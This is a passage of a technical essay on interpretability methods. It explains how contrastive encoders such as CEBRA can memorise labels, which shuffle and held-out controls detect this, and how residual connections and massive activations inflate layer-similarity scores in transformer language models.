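A label-guided encoder learns from the labels which samples belong together, so two fits with the same labels may agree whatever the activations contain. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the rule for drawing pairs need not be related to the process that generated the data. They see this as useful because a researcher can try several labels and see which ones the recordings support. But this works only if labels that the activations do not represent give a visibly worse result.

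### Labels on a ring

Suppose a researcher records GPT-2 medium's activations for 1,000 tokens and labels each token with the hour of the day that the text mentions. Positive pairs are tokens with similar hours. An encoder can reach a low loss by arranging the tokens by hour around a circle of radius 1, like the numbers on a clock face. Two fits that do this have an R² of 1.

Now the researcher shuffles the activations, so that each token keeps its label but gets another token's vector. The vectors no longer carry any information about the hours. An encoder can still produce the same clock face, because it receives 1,024 numbers per token and has only 1,000 tokens to place. If no vector is a linear combination of the others, even a linear map can send each one to any chosen point, so the encoder works as a lookup table. On these 1,000 tokens, the fits to real and shuffled activations match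 with an R² of 1, and a decoder can read the hour from either without error.

The difference appears on tokens that neither encoder has seen. If GPT-2 represents the hour, the encoder trained on real activations can learn a rule that connects the vector to the hour, and it will place new tokens roughly where they belong. The shuffled activations contained no such rule. If the second encoder scatters the new tokens around the circle at random, while the first places them correctly, the R² between the two embeddings is −1. (The average squared distance between two unrelated points on the circle is 2, and the variance is 1.)

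Comparing two runs on new tokens does not always show whether the activations produce their agreement. Two linear encoders that start from zero weights and learn the same positions by gradient descent on the squared error end up identical. Both then give any new token the same position, even if they learned from shuffled activations and the positions have nothing to do with the hours. It is safer to train the two encoders on different tokens, or to check whether the hour can be decoded from new tokens.

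### Shuffled labels and shuffled recordings

Schneider and colleagues ran a shuffle control on the rat data by permuting the position and direction labels over time. The resulting embedding had no visible structure, and its loss was considerably higher. When they decoded position from the embeddings, the true labels gave an R² of 73.35% and a median error of 5.8 centimetres, while the shuffled labels gave −49.90% and 44.7 centimetres.

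The shuffled figures are about what an uninformative embedding should give. Two random positions on a 1.6-metre track are a median of 47 centimetres apart. A nearest-neighbour decoder that averages the positions of k unrelated samples has an expected R² of −1/k, which is −100% for one neighbour and −25% for four, two of the settings tested.

This result also fits their theory, in which the best embedding spreads the samples evenly over the sphere if the label and the activity are unrelated. According to CEBRA's user guide, the embedding "will collapse" with labels that the data do not encode, so users can rule those labels out. However, the theory assumes unlimited data. In a finite recording, almost every pattern of activity occurs only once, so some function always maps each pattern to its label, even if that function cannot predict the labels of new patterns.

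In issue 226 on CEBRA's GitHub page, *How to test for: overfitting in CEBRA Supervised Embeddings*, the user Jake Graving reported that this happens in practice. Graving shuffled the neural data in the example rat and monkey recordings and left the labels intact. The embeddings remained highly consistent with those of the real data, decoding accuracy stayed high and the loss stayed low. Graving concluded that one should expect high consistency from any sufficiently flexible encoder, and called for the paper to be corrected or, failing that, retracted. The code, *cebra_shuffle_overfit*, dates from February and March 2025.

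Graving later edited the post and withdrew most of the criticism. In the edited version, Graving limits the problem to small datasets, large models and long training, and says that a validation set and the loss curves reveal it. Graving adds that the published results came from held-out test sets, and that CEBRA's demos now give validation more prominence.

### How both results can be true

For the decoding test, Schneider and colleagues split the rat recordings by lap and measured the position error on laps outside the training set. A lookup table can do very well on the training laps and still fail this test. Their simulation was less strict because they computed its score over the whole dataset, including the 80% in the training set. As calculated earlier, an encoder that had only memorised the labels could have scored about 0.90 in the simulation.

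A larger encoder also makes memorising much easier. For a rat with 120 recorded neurons, the five-layer encoder has about 17,000 weights with the default 32 hidden units and about 180,000 with 128. CEBRA's user guide recommends increasing the number of hidden units and output dimensions if runs disagree. This can be good advice, since an encoder that is too small may never reach the optimum, but the resulting rise in consistency could also come from memorising. The loss on held-out data distinguishes these two causes, unlike the training loss. The guide's rule of thumb is that a well-trained model should have a loss below about 6.1, but an encoder that has only memorised the training data can easily meet this threshold, since even a useless embedding has a loss of 6.24 with 512 negatives.

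The two experiments also differ in what they shuffled, which affects how their results can be interpreted. To choose a positive partner for a sample, CEBRA looks up how far the rat moved in some quarter-second and takes another sample that far away. Shuffling the neural data leaves these distances unchanged, so the pairing rule still describes a ring that an encoder can memorise. If a researcher shuffles the labels and the software then computes the distances from the shuffled labels, they become distances between unrelated positions. Half of them are longer than 47 centimetres if the rat's positions are evenly spread. The pairs no longer describe a ring, so even an encoder that could memorise everything would not produce one. An unstructured embedding from shuffled labels is therefore weak evidence that the encoder cannot memorise. Shifting the whole series of labels in time avoids this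 problem because it preserves the distances moved. When the laps take similar amounts of time, though, some shifts will nearly restore the original match between labels and neural data.

Shuffling individual time bins also leaves neighbouring windows overlapping, because the rat encoder reads ten bins at once and adjacent windows share nine of them. If a random split puts one window in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, the encoder can place the test window by its resemblance to the training window. The held-out data should be a separate block of time, at least ten bins away from the training data.

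Both kinds of shuffle appear in recent mouse research. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) describes CEBRA fits to true and shuffled labels, using 24 neurons of one type and 19 of another. The researchers upsampled data from three trials fourfold and allowed up to 100,000 training steps. A small dataset and long training are two of the conditions in Graving's warning, so the 30% of the data they held out for testing is an important safeguard. It would be less effective if upsampled copies of the same moment were in both the training and test sets.

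*Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* (2025) instead compares the embeddings with embeddings of shuffled neural data. The researchers then trained a decoder on a random 70% of the embedded samples and tested it on the rest. If the encoder has already trained on the test samples and their labels, it may have placed those samples by label. Splitting the embedded samples cannot detect this memorisation, so the data have to be split before the encoder is trained.

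### Where the shape comes from

If the clock-face embedding passes the test on new tokens, GPT-2's activations contain the hour, but the ring may still come from the labels. The researcher paired 23:00 with midnight, and a flexible encoder can arrange any decodable quantity in whatever shape the pairs describe. The activations themselves might represent the 24 hours as 24 unrelated points.

One way to test this is to scramble the labels consistently, for instance by relabeling every 3:00 as 17:00 and every 17:00 as 8:00. Each hour still has a single label, so the activations still determine the label. If an encoder fits the scrambled labels just as well on new tokens, the order of the hours around the original ring came from the labels the researcher chose. With only 24 distinct hours, an encoder could easily fit both.

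Schneider and colleagues ran a similar test on the mice that watched a film ten times. They shuffled the order of the image features that served as labels, using the same shuffled order in every repeat, and decoding was poor. The image features alone therefore did not produce the good decoding seen with the correct order. The experiment does not fully settle where the shape came from, because the shuffle also replaces the small steps between neighbouring frames with large, irregular ones, which makes the pairing rule harder to learn.

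The ring that CEBRA-Time found in the rat data is stronger evidence, because none of its pairs directly connects the third lap to the seventh. An encoder that had learned only the order of events could have produced one long path with no overlap between laps. Schneider and colleagues found that CEBRA-Time also captured the ten repeats of the film in the mouse data, although nothing in its pairing rule indicated when the film restarted. This structure must have come from the neurons' activity.

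But time is also a kind of label, and two time-only fits could agree because both memorised the same sequence. Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?* that contrastive encoders can overfit without labels. A time-only fit therefore also needs to be checked on held-out data, which iTuna's notebook provides.

### Training on several recordings together

CEBRA can also train on several recordings at once. Each recording has its own encoder, because the neurons differ, but all the encoders map into the same space. Since positive pairs can span recordings, some agreement between them is part of the training objective. Encoders that can memorise would reach this agreement on shuffled recordings too.

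Schneider and colleagues compared joint with separate training across the 12 ordered pairs of four animals. Joint training improved consistency more clearly for the mice watching the film (t = −5.80, p = 0.00006, at a decoding accuracy of 60%) than for the rats (t = −2.22). The t-values are negative because the test subtracted the joint scores from the separate ones. Jointly trained models eventually decoded as well as separately trained ones, but they needed more training steps or a higher learning rate.

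The equal decoding performance shows that the encoders did not become more consistent by discarding position. They may still have discarded differences between the animals, which a test that decodes only the label would not detect. CEBRA's user guide recommends joint training for more consistent embeddings, but warns that it limits the influence of variation specific to one session. A joint fit is therefore a poor starting point for finding out whether two animals or two language models differ.

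The same problem would arise with two language models that read the same text. If the researcher pairs each token's activation in one model with the same token's activation in the other, training the encoders jointly may make the embeddings agree even if one model has random weights. The random model's activations still depend on the token, which may be enough for an encoder to map them to the matching embeddings, even on new text. It is more informative to compare encoders trained separately, without pairs between the models.

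### Emotion labels in two language models

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied label-guided CEBRA to language models. They took words that people associate with 26 emotions, such as joy, fear and nostalgia, and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features each word activated in Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. For each model, they embedded 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words in three dimensions, using the emotions as labels. They trained for 50,000 steps, compared with the 10,000 that Schneider and colleagues used for their main rat embeddings.

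When Wu and colleagues coloured the words by human ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how intense), they saw clear gradients. All three dimensions correlated significantly with both ratings. They concluded that valence and arousal underlie the geometry of the models' emotion spaces.

For the CEBRA step, they describe no held-out words, shuffled fit or refit from another seed. They show the four embeddings, one per language and model, side by side but give no consistency score. These omissions matter because the encoders could easily have memorised the labels. Gemma's inputs had 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese, and Llama's had 13,107 and 16,886. Three of the four fits had more features than words, so even a linear encoder might have been able to place every word by its label.

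An encoder that memorised the labels would produce 26 tight clusters spread over the sphere. Because positive pairs always share an emotion, the loss would hardly depend on which clusters were neighbours. If 26 clusters of equal size were arranged at random, the correlation between one axis and the clusters' average valence would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Across individual words, this would fall to about 0.14 if the emotion labels accounted for half the variance in valence. The test treated each of the 7,178 English words with ratings as an independent observation, so a correlation of about 0.05 was enough for significance. A random arrangement would exceed this roughly seven times in ten.

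Chance would rarely produce agreement for every dimension, both ratings, both languages and both models, so the pattern in the embeddings is probably not due to chance alone. But it could still come from the labels. If the data list a word such as "panic" under both fear and horror, the encoder receives the same input with two labels and has to place the two emotions near each other. The similarity would then reflect people's word associations and not the language model, even if refits reproduced it perfectly.

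Other parts of the study have better controls. Wu and colleagues predicted the valence and arousal of words directly from the features, with five-fold cross-validation and ten seeds. They compared the results with 10,000 shuffles of the test ratings, where the 95th-percentile correlation was at most 0.01. They also tested the clustering of emotions in the full feature space against 1,000 shuffles of the labels. These tests are good evidence that the features contain information about valence and arousal. The narrower claim that these two qualities organise the space depends much more on the three-dimensional embeddings. Refitting the embeddings to shuffled features and testing them on held-out words would show how much of their structure came from the labels.

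### Controls and what they exclude

| Control | Result that supports the embedding | What this excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations, labels intact | Agreement with the real fit disappears | The labels and encoder produce the agreement by themselves | The labels determine the shape of a real signal |
| Shuffled labels | The structure disappears and the loss rises | The encoder produces the same structure with any labels | Memorisation, if the shuffle also spoiled the pairing rule |
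| Held-out data | The label can be decoded and separate fits still agree | The encoder only memorised its training samples | Near-duplicates on both sides of the split; a shape set by the labels |
| Consistently scrambled labels | The fit to new samples gets worse | The encoder can arrange the samples in any order equally well | The true order is merely easier to learn |
| Time-only fit | It matches the label-guided fit on new samples | The structure depends on the supplied labels | Both fits follow a slow drift or the position in the text |
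| Untrained source model | The structure is absent or much weaker | The input and architecture alone produce the structure | Training made the label easier to decode, but the labels still set the shape |

The untrained model is a control available only for artificial networks, since nobody can record from a rat's brain before it has learned anything. It is particularly useful for text, because words such as "joy" and "joyful" may share a token, so even a network with random weights can give them similar activations. The researcher has to fit a new encoder to the untrained activations, with the same labels and settings, because an encoder fitted to the trained model would probably fail on them for reasons unrelated to the question.

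A single shuffled fit also gives little information about how much the result varies by chance. If the real fit scores higher on held-out data than each of 19 fits to independently shuffled activations, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. With 99 shuffles, it can be as low as 0.01. Each shuffled fit needs the same search over settings as the real one.

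## Comparing embeddings across the layers of a residual network

The architecture of the source model can make embeddings agree, just as labels can. Each transformer layer adds an update to the residual stream, so if the update is small, the vector stays almost the same whatever the layer computes. Embeddings fitted before and after that layer will then usually be similar too.

### What addition alone produces

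Suppose an update is at right angles to the current vector and r times as long. By Pythagoras, the new vector is √(1 + r²) times as long as the old one, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√(1 + r²). For an update a tenth as long as the vector, this is 0.995. If every later update has the same relative length and is at right angles to everything before it, the cosines multiply, and two states 24 layers apart have a cosine of 0.89.

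Random updates nearly meet this condition, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. But it is not enough for each update to be at right angles only to the current vector, because updates that all lay in one plane could still turn the vector by 5.7 degrees per layer, or 137 degrees over 24 layers.

R² behaves similarly. If the updates are independent of the current vectors and have r² times the current vectors' variance, the best linear prediction of the next layer is the current layer itself, with an R² of 1/(1 + r²).

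| Length of update (r) | Cosine, neighbouring layers | R², neighbouring layers | Cosine, 24 layers apart | R², 24 layers apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Even when the updates are completely unrelated to the vector, the R² between neighbouring layers therefore stays above 0.9, iTuna's rule of thumb for reliable embeddings, until the updates are a third as long as the vector.

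A low-dimensional embedding can make the updates even harder to detect. Suppose the embedding consists of the first three principal components, which account for 30% of the variance at some layer, and random updates with r = 0.1 are spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions. Only 3/1,024 of each update's variance falls within the embedding, so after 24 layers the R² between the first and last embedding is 0.997.

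Sarfati and colleagues showed this inheritance in a real model by resetting layers 13 to 24 of GPT-2 medium to random weights and leaving the earlier layers alone. The paths stopped advancing at layer 12 and then diffused around the place they had reached. Embeddings of layers 12 and 24 would probably agree well in this network, even though the last 12 layers had no learned weights.

A useful baseline shuffles a layer's real updates among the samples before adding them. This keeps their sizes and directions but breaks the link between each update and the vector that produced it. If R² is no higher with the real updates than with the shuffled ones, the agreement comes from the inherited part.

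### Near-linear maps between neighbouring layers

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) fits the best linear map from each layer's vectors to the next layer's and reports an R² of about 0.99 in models from several families. The result attracted attention as a discovery about transformers. The R² is computed on the same vectors used to fit the map, so a high value means little unless there are many more tokens than dimensions.

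When they subtracted the earlier layer's vectors and predicted only the updates, the score fell considerably. They attributed the high original score partly to the small size of the updates. The table shows that small updates alone can produce a high score, since updates a tenth as long as the earlier layer's vector give an R² of 0.99 even if they are unrelated to that vector.

Layers can also become less linear as their vectors become more similar. This happened when Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with a penalty that pushed the vectors of neighbouring layers to point in similar directions. They suggest that the models may have compensated with more nonlinear processing.

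Later research has focused on what the layers add. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) measures how well a linear map predicts the output of each feed-forward (MLP) block on held-out data. It concludes that this linearity is learned and does not follow from the architecture. It reports the median R² across output coordinates as well as the overall R², because a few coordinates with very large variance can inflate the overall figure.

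*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng et al., 2024) studied 38 language models. It measured how small changes in each layer's input alter the layer's update, excluding the residual connection, which carries the vector forward unchanged. The directions with the strongest effects lined up across layers in trained models but not in untrained ones. Inheritance through the residual connections can't alone explain this alignment, because the untrained models have the same connections. The alignment is therefore better evidence that different layers perform related operations than a similarity score of 0.99 is.

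Training may also keep the layers in a common set of coordinates. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 16-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared the input direction to which each layer's weights respond most strongly. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' directions was 0.96, but it fell to 0.26 without the nonlinear activation function and to 0.36 without residual connections. They argue that residual connections send similar error signals to all layers, and that the nonlinearity prevents the layers' weights from drifting apart by rotation. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) likewise argues that residual connections remove the ambiguity of rotation between layers, so a sample's vectors can be meaningfully compared across layers directly by their cosine.

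### Three designs for comparing layers

Researchers can fit a separate embedding to each layer and align the embeddings afterwards. Because each layer gets axes that suit it, this design can reveal a ring at layer 20 that is absent at layer 5. But the alignment removes every difference that a linear map can undo. If a layer mainly rotates the residual stream, or stretches one direction so that this direction has more influence later on, the aligned embeddings look the same before and after that layer.

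Sarfati and colleagues computed separate principal axes for each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium, then predicted the vectors at later layers using only the rotation and stretching of these axes. A linear classifier could not tell the predicted positions from the real ones. For individual tokens, the errors looked like random noise whose variance grew by about 20% per layer. An alignment that allows any linear map would discard the regular part of the movement between layers and keep mostly the errors, which could be a serious loss in practice.

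A single encoder for all layers puts them in the same coordinates, which preserves movement between layers, but the shared axes may not suit every layer. With PCA or an autoencoder, a layer whose vectors are ten times as long counts a hundred times as much in the fit. Aubry and colleagues found that the vectors in trained models grow roughly exponentially with depth, so the late layers largely determine the axes. Rescaling each layer prevents this but hides the growth. The leading axes may also mostly reflect depth, if most of the variance comes from a shift that all inputs share. With a contrastive encoder, treating the same token at neighbouring layers as a positive pair would directly train the encoder to make those layers agree.

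The third design embeds only each layer's update. The residual connection then no longer produces agreement between layers by itself, so any agreement is evidence about what the layers do. However, the embedding omits whatever a layer leaves unchanged. For example, a ring that arises at layer 5 and passes unchanged through layer 20 does not appear in layer 20's update. The encoder's rescaling can also make updates that hardly affect the stream look important.

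It is best to subtract one layer's activations from the next before fitting the encoder, rather than subtract the embeddings afterwards. If each layer's embedding has an independent fitting error, the embedding differences between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 2 and 3 both contain layer 2's error, with opposite signs. When the errors are equally large, the errors in the two differences have a correlation of −0.5 that is unrelated to the source model.

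*ReSAE* (2026) fits a linear map (plus a shift) from one chosen layer to the next and trains a sparse autoencoder on what the map cannot predict. This removes more than subtracting one layer's activations from the next's. If a layer doubled an existing signal, for example, subtraction would leave the added copy, but removing the map's prediction would leave nothing.

### Fernando and Guitchounts on Llama 3.1

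In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used a single encoder for all layers. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They took recordings before the attention block and before the MLP block in each of 32 layers, which gave 64 successive states, each with 4,096 coordinates, which they called units.

Fernando and Guitchounts correlated each unit's value at one state of the residual stream with its value at the next, across passages. The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. Some continuity is expected because addition carries every coordinate forward, whichever axes one chooses, but Fernando and Guitchounts found it surprising because nothing in the stream's design makes its individual coordinates special. Adding an unrelated update with a standard deviation three quarters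 as large as the unit's own would still give a correlation of 0.8. The rise with depth is more informative because it suggests that the updates become smaller relative to the stream, even though their absolute size increased.

They also reported that the mutual information between successive states, which measures any kind of statistical dependence, dropped sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. They took this to mean that the model reorganises information. But their printed formula sums probability densities without multiplying by the size of the grid cells, and such a sum shrinks as the activations spread out. The activations were growing at the same time, so the drop may be partly an effect of scale.

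They also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from one state to the next and counted the turns of the resulting curve. The curves averaged 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layer order. They described the curves as similar to unstable periodic orbits.

A random walk would give nearly the same number of rotations. Suppose a unit changes by an independent, normally distributed amount at each of the 63 steps, and its rate of change at a point is the average of the steps before and after. The curve tends to circle clockwise because the value rises when the rate is positive and falls when it is negative. Its direction turns by an average of 90°/√2, or about 64°, per step, so 62 turns make about 11 full rotations. Shuffling the points also destroys this pattern, so the control cannot distinguish an orbit from a random walk.

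An autoencoder compressed each state to two numbers. The average path curved at first, then straightened, with growing distances between successive states. The autoencoder reconstructed the early layers worst. This is expected with a squared-error loss because the late vectors are much longer, so it does not show that the early layers are more complex. PCA on all the states together also gave a consistent path. Later layers needed fewer components, but this may also reflect their longer vectors rather than lower complexity.

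They then moved the model's state to other points on the PCA map. While the model processed the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", they replaced its state at a chosen layer with one of about 100 points on a grid and followed it for the next 12 states. Each replacement was the average activation over all layers and passages, with only its two leading components changed. The other 4,094 components stayed at their average values, so they contained nothing specific to the sentence.

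Fernando and Guitchounts report in their full paper that activations displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered well, while those displaced at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from the normal path. In a shorter conference version, they describe a pull toward the original positions at layers 0 and 7 and none at later layers, and call the result preliminary. The two accounts conflict about layers 0, 15 and 23, so whether the model corrects its own path remains unsettled. Running the same test on an untrained copy would help to show whether any recovery comes from training.

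Fernando and Guitchounts did not report refitting the autoencoder from another seed, so it is unclear whether a second fit would give the same curve in their plot. The conference version omits the autoencoder. PCA needs no seed, but its two axes could change if the researchers rescaled the layers or left some out. They mention similar results from a second model, Gemma 2, without showing the data.

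### Blocks of similar layers

A heatmap of linear CKA between every pair of layers in a large network often contains a bright square, which means that a long run of layers has almost the same representation. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced these blocks in image networks to a small fraction of the images.

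Within a block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance and was nearly the same in every layer. The CKA between two layers is then close to the squared cosine between their first components. Most images had small values on this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. These few had blue backgrounds in one copy of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another copy trained from a different seed. Plain blue images strongly activated the first copy, but plain white images did not.

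When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant pictures, the block disappeared in all three copies they examined. In one copy, leaving out 1% was enough. The dominant pictures differed between seeds, so layers that agreed closely within one network disagreed with the corresponding layers of another. Agreement across layers is therefore weak evidence of agreement across training runs.

More recent work on transformers still interprets such blocks as stages of processing. *CAST* (2025), for example, uses them to divide a transformer into early feature extraction, middle compression and late specialisation. These stages may be real, but the blocks alone don't show that they are, because language models also have dominant examples that could produce such blocks.

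### How a few huge activations inflate the scores

In many language models, one token, usually the first, acquires a vector hundreds or thousands of times as long as the other tokens' vectors. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that these massive activations arise abruptly in a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, this happens in layer 7, mostly through the feed-forward block. Afterwards, the vector keeps nearly the same direction across layers and texts. Residual connections seem to preserve it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows that in a small network without them, massive activations appeared in the first layer but gradually faded.

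One such token can determine the score for a whole text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, where 999 have vectors of length 1 and one has a vector of length 100, the long vector accounts for 10,000 of the 10,999 units of squared length, or 91%. If two layers have only that vector in common, R² is still about 0.91 and linear CKA is at least about 0.99.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved the general version in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. The squared length along the leading direction is at least M + αR, where M is the squared length of the huge vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the others line up with it. If M is large enough, that direction therefore dominates regardless of the other tokens. In Llama 3 8B, they prevented the huge vector from forming by deleting the first MLP block's update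 to the first token. The representation's entropy, which measures how evenly it uses its directions, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

In the models studied, the huge vector typically persisted from about 20% to 85% of the depth. A bright block in the middle could therefore mark the layers where one token's vector is very long. A researcher can check this by recomputing the scores without the first token.

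A coordinate with unusually large values is a different problem, because it can affect every token. If it equals 100 for all tokens and the rest of each vector has length 10, even unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Subtracting the average vector removes this effect if the coordinate is constant, but not if it varies widely across tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also reports that one or two principal components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with such values.

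*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) handles outliers by removing the five highest-variance coordinates before computing CKA. The choice of five is a judgement call, and the model may use information in those coordinates, so it is sensible to report the score with and without them.

### A trajectory study with shuffled layers

Pandey and colleagues used more careful controls than most studies of paths through a network. They passed 150 short prompts through GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, usually averaged all of a prompt's token vectors at each layer, and measured the resulting path in the full activation space.

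Prompts about the same subject (animals, vehicles or emotions) moved closer together in the middle and late layers, relative to other prompts. The average distance to other groups minus the average distance within a group peaked at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model. In a control with randomly assigned subjects, the peak was only 0.02 or 0.03, so the grouping by subject is not a chance result of comparing small groups. The control doesn't test the other findings.

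Paths for reasoning prompts also bent more from layer to layer, by an average of 0.71 to 0.83 radians, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for small changes in wording. Pandey and colleagues ran the same prompts through an untrained copy of each model, which they call the random-embedding control, and the differences between kinds of prompt fell below 0.05 radians. So architecture and input alone do not explain the bending. But reasoning prompts may also differ in length and vocabulary, and a trained model could respond to those differences. Pandey and colleagues present curvature as a possible measure of complexity that needs testing on more prompts.

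The untrained models also show directly how much agreement between layers is built in. Cosines between their neighbouring layers were above 0.92 throughout. In trained GPT-2, the cosines were 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter, so training reduced agreement here. Pandey and colleagues interpret the three ranges as phases that all three models share. However, they place the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model, so the boundaries match partly because of how they were defined.

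The shuffled-layer control rules out much less. It puts the layers in random order before computing the path, which makes almost any gradual path longer and its turns sharper. For example, if a path consists of 24 random steps of equal length, all at right angles to one another, visiting its 25 points in random order makes it about 2.8 times as long, even though the original steps had no structure. The control confirms that neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones, which addition already ensures. Shuffling the layers changes where the distance between subject groups at a given layer appears in the sequence, but not the distance itself.

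Pandey and colleagues ran PCA, UMAP and t-SNE with three seeds each and checked that the plots looked consistent. This is more than most such studies do, but the paper includes no consistency score.

Two results need clarification. The paper reports that the two meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bank" move 5.6 times as far apart in GPT-2 by the last layer, but the caption of the corresponding plot gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data". Also, if the averages over tokens for Qwen2.5-1.5B included a token with activations in the thousands, prompts on all subjects should look nearly identical in the middle layers, which is hard to reconcile with the clear separation reported for that model.

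Aubry and colleagues measured how straight the paths are in many more models. Their score rescales every step to length 1, then divides the number of layers L by the straight-line distance from the path's start to its end. A straight path scores 1, and a path whose steps are all at right angles to one another scores √L. Untrained models averaged 6.54, about the score of a path with 43 steps at right angles, while trained models averaged 4.25, so training made the paths straighter. Sarfati and colleagues described the paths in untrained GPT-2 as straight, but they used low-dimensional projections, which can hide most of the sideways movement.

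### Whether similar depths match across models

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares every layer of one model with every layer of another by checking which texts are nearest neighbours in each. Across a wide range of models, layers at the same fraction of the total depth tended to match best, so layer 10 of a 12-layer model need not correspond to layer 10 of a 40-layer one. The pattern was weaker in the later layers, which all resembled one another. Huge activations are less of a problem for this method, because one very long vector changes few of the other texts' neighbours.

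The result supports comparing models by relative depth, but it doesn't show that they go through the same steps. Every language model starts with a vector for the current token and ends with one used to predict the next token. If both models make this change gradually, layers at the same relative depth may match best even if the computations in between differ.

Which layers match best also depends on the similarity measure. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares sparse-autoencoder features in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. SVCCA and RSA gave the highest similarity in the middle layers, but correlations between matched features were highest in early and late layers, for example between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger.

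Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, avoided the problem of matching depths by comparing models with the same architecture. They used six pairs, each a base model and a version trained further in reasoning. They embedded places in the network, 11 per layer, rather than tokens, according to the CKA between the activations at those places. Both models in a pair have the same residual connections, so agreement that comes from the architecture should largely cancel in the comparison.

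The aligned profiles had similar overall shapes, but each pair differed most within a run of layers covering 15 to 35% of the network. These were not simply the layers whose weights had changed most. Lee and colleagues then copied the weights from this run into a third version of the model, trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems used to find the layers, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. The altered models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% when the copied layers came from elsewhere.

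The location was much less stable than this success suggests. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis using the competition problems as input, the new run of layers overlapped the original in only two of the six pairs for one set of problems, and in none for the other. Copying the newly chosen layers was also less effective, even on the problems used to find them.

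## Comparing embeddings across separately trained models

If encoders fitted to two separately trained language models produce different embeddings, the models may represent the text differently, or the encoder may give a different result on every run, so that even two fits to the same model would disagree. A researcher can't distinguish these explanations with one fit per model, because the source model and the encoder's seed change together.

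### Agreement within and between models

Fitting the encoder to each model several times, with a new seed each time, makes it possible to separate encoder noise from differences between the models. Four source models with five fits each give 20 embeddings and 190 pairs, of which 40 are from the same model and 150 are from different models. Encoder noise lowers R² in all 190 pairs, but differences between the models lower it only in the 150 cross-model pairs.

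A simple model turns the two averages into an estimate of how much the source models share. After alignment, write one axis of the embedding that encoder seed e produces on model m as

z_{m,e} = s + a_m + ε_{m,e}

where s is the part that all models have in common, a_m is the part that every fit to model m repeats but other models lack, and ε_{m,e} is specific to one fit. Suppose that these parts are uncorrelated and have variances S, A and E, which add up to 1. Two fits to the same model then have a correlation of S + A, and two fits to different models have a correlation of S. R² is the square of the correlation, so

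√(R² between models / R² within models) = S / (S + A)

This is the proportion of the repeatable variance that the models share. Psychologists have used the same correction for noisy tests since Charles Spearman published it in 1904.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| R² within models | R² between models | Shared proportion of what repeats | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
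| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 | The encoder is reliable and the models agree |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.71 | The encoder is reliable and the models differ |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 | The encoder is unreliable, with little sign that the models differ |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 | The encoder is unreliable and the models differ |

Someone with only one fit per model would see only the second column, where 0.45 and 0.48 look the same. When the scores are 0.90 and 0.45, differences between the models account for 28% of the variance and encoder noise for 5%. When they are 0.50 and 0.48, the models account for about 1% and noise for 29%. Longer training or a wider encoder might raise the score of 0.48 but would do little to raise the score of 0.45.

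An average score can hide a split between groups of fits. Suppose that three of five fits to a model find the correct ring, and the other two find the ring with its arcs rejoined in the same wrong order, which has an R² of about 0.35 with the correct one. Four of the ten pairs then score 1 and six score 0.35. The average is 0.61, although no pair scores close to that. Plotting all the scores would show the split.

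As with the four rats, the scores between models are not independent, and one unusual model would affect half of them. Using more encoder seeds makes the estimates for these four models more precise but provides no information about how a fifth model would compare.

Fits to the same model receive exactly the same coordinates, an advantage that fits to different models lack. Some encoders are sensitive to the choice of coordinates. For example, standardising each unit's activations before fitting gives a different result if the axes are rotated first. To measure the effect, a researcher can create a third group of fits by applying a random rotation to one model's activations and refitting the encoder. The rotation leaves the information unchanged, so any drop in agreement comes from the encoder's dependence on the coordinates.

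### How closely retrained networks match

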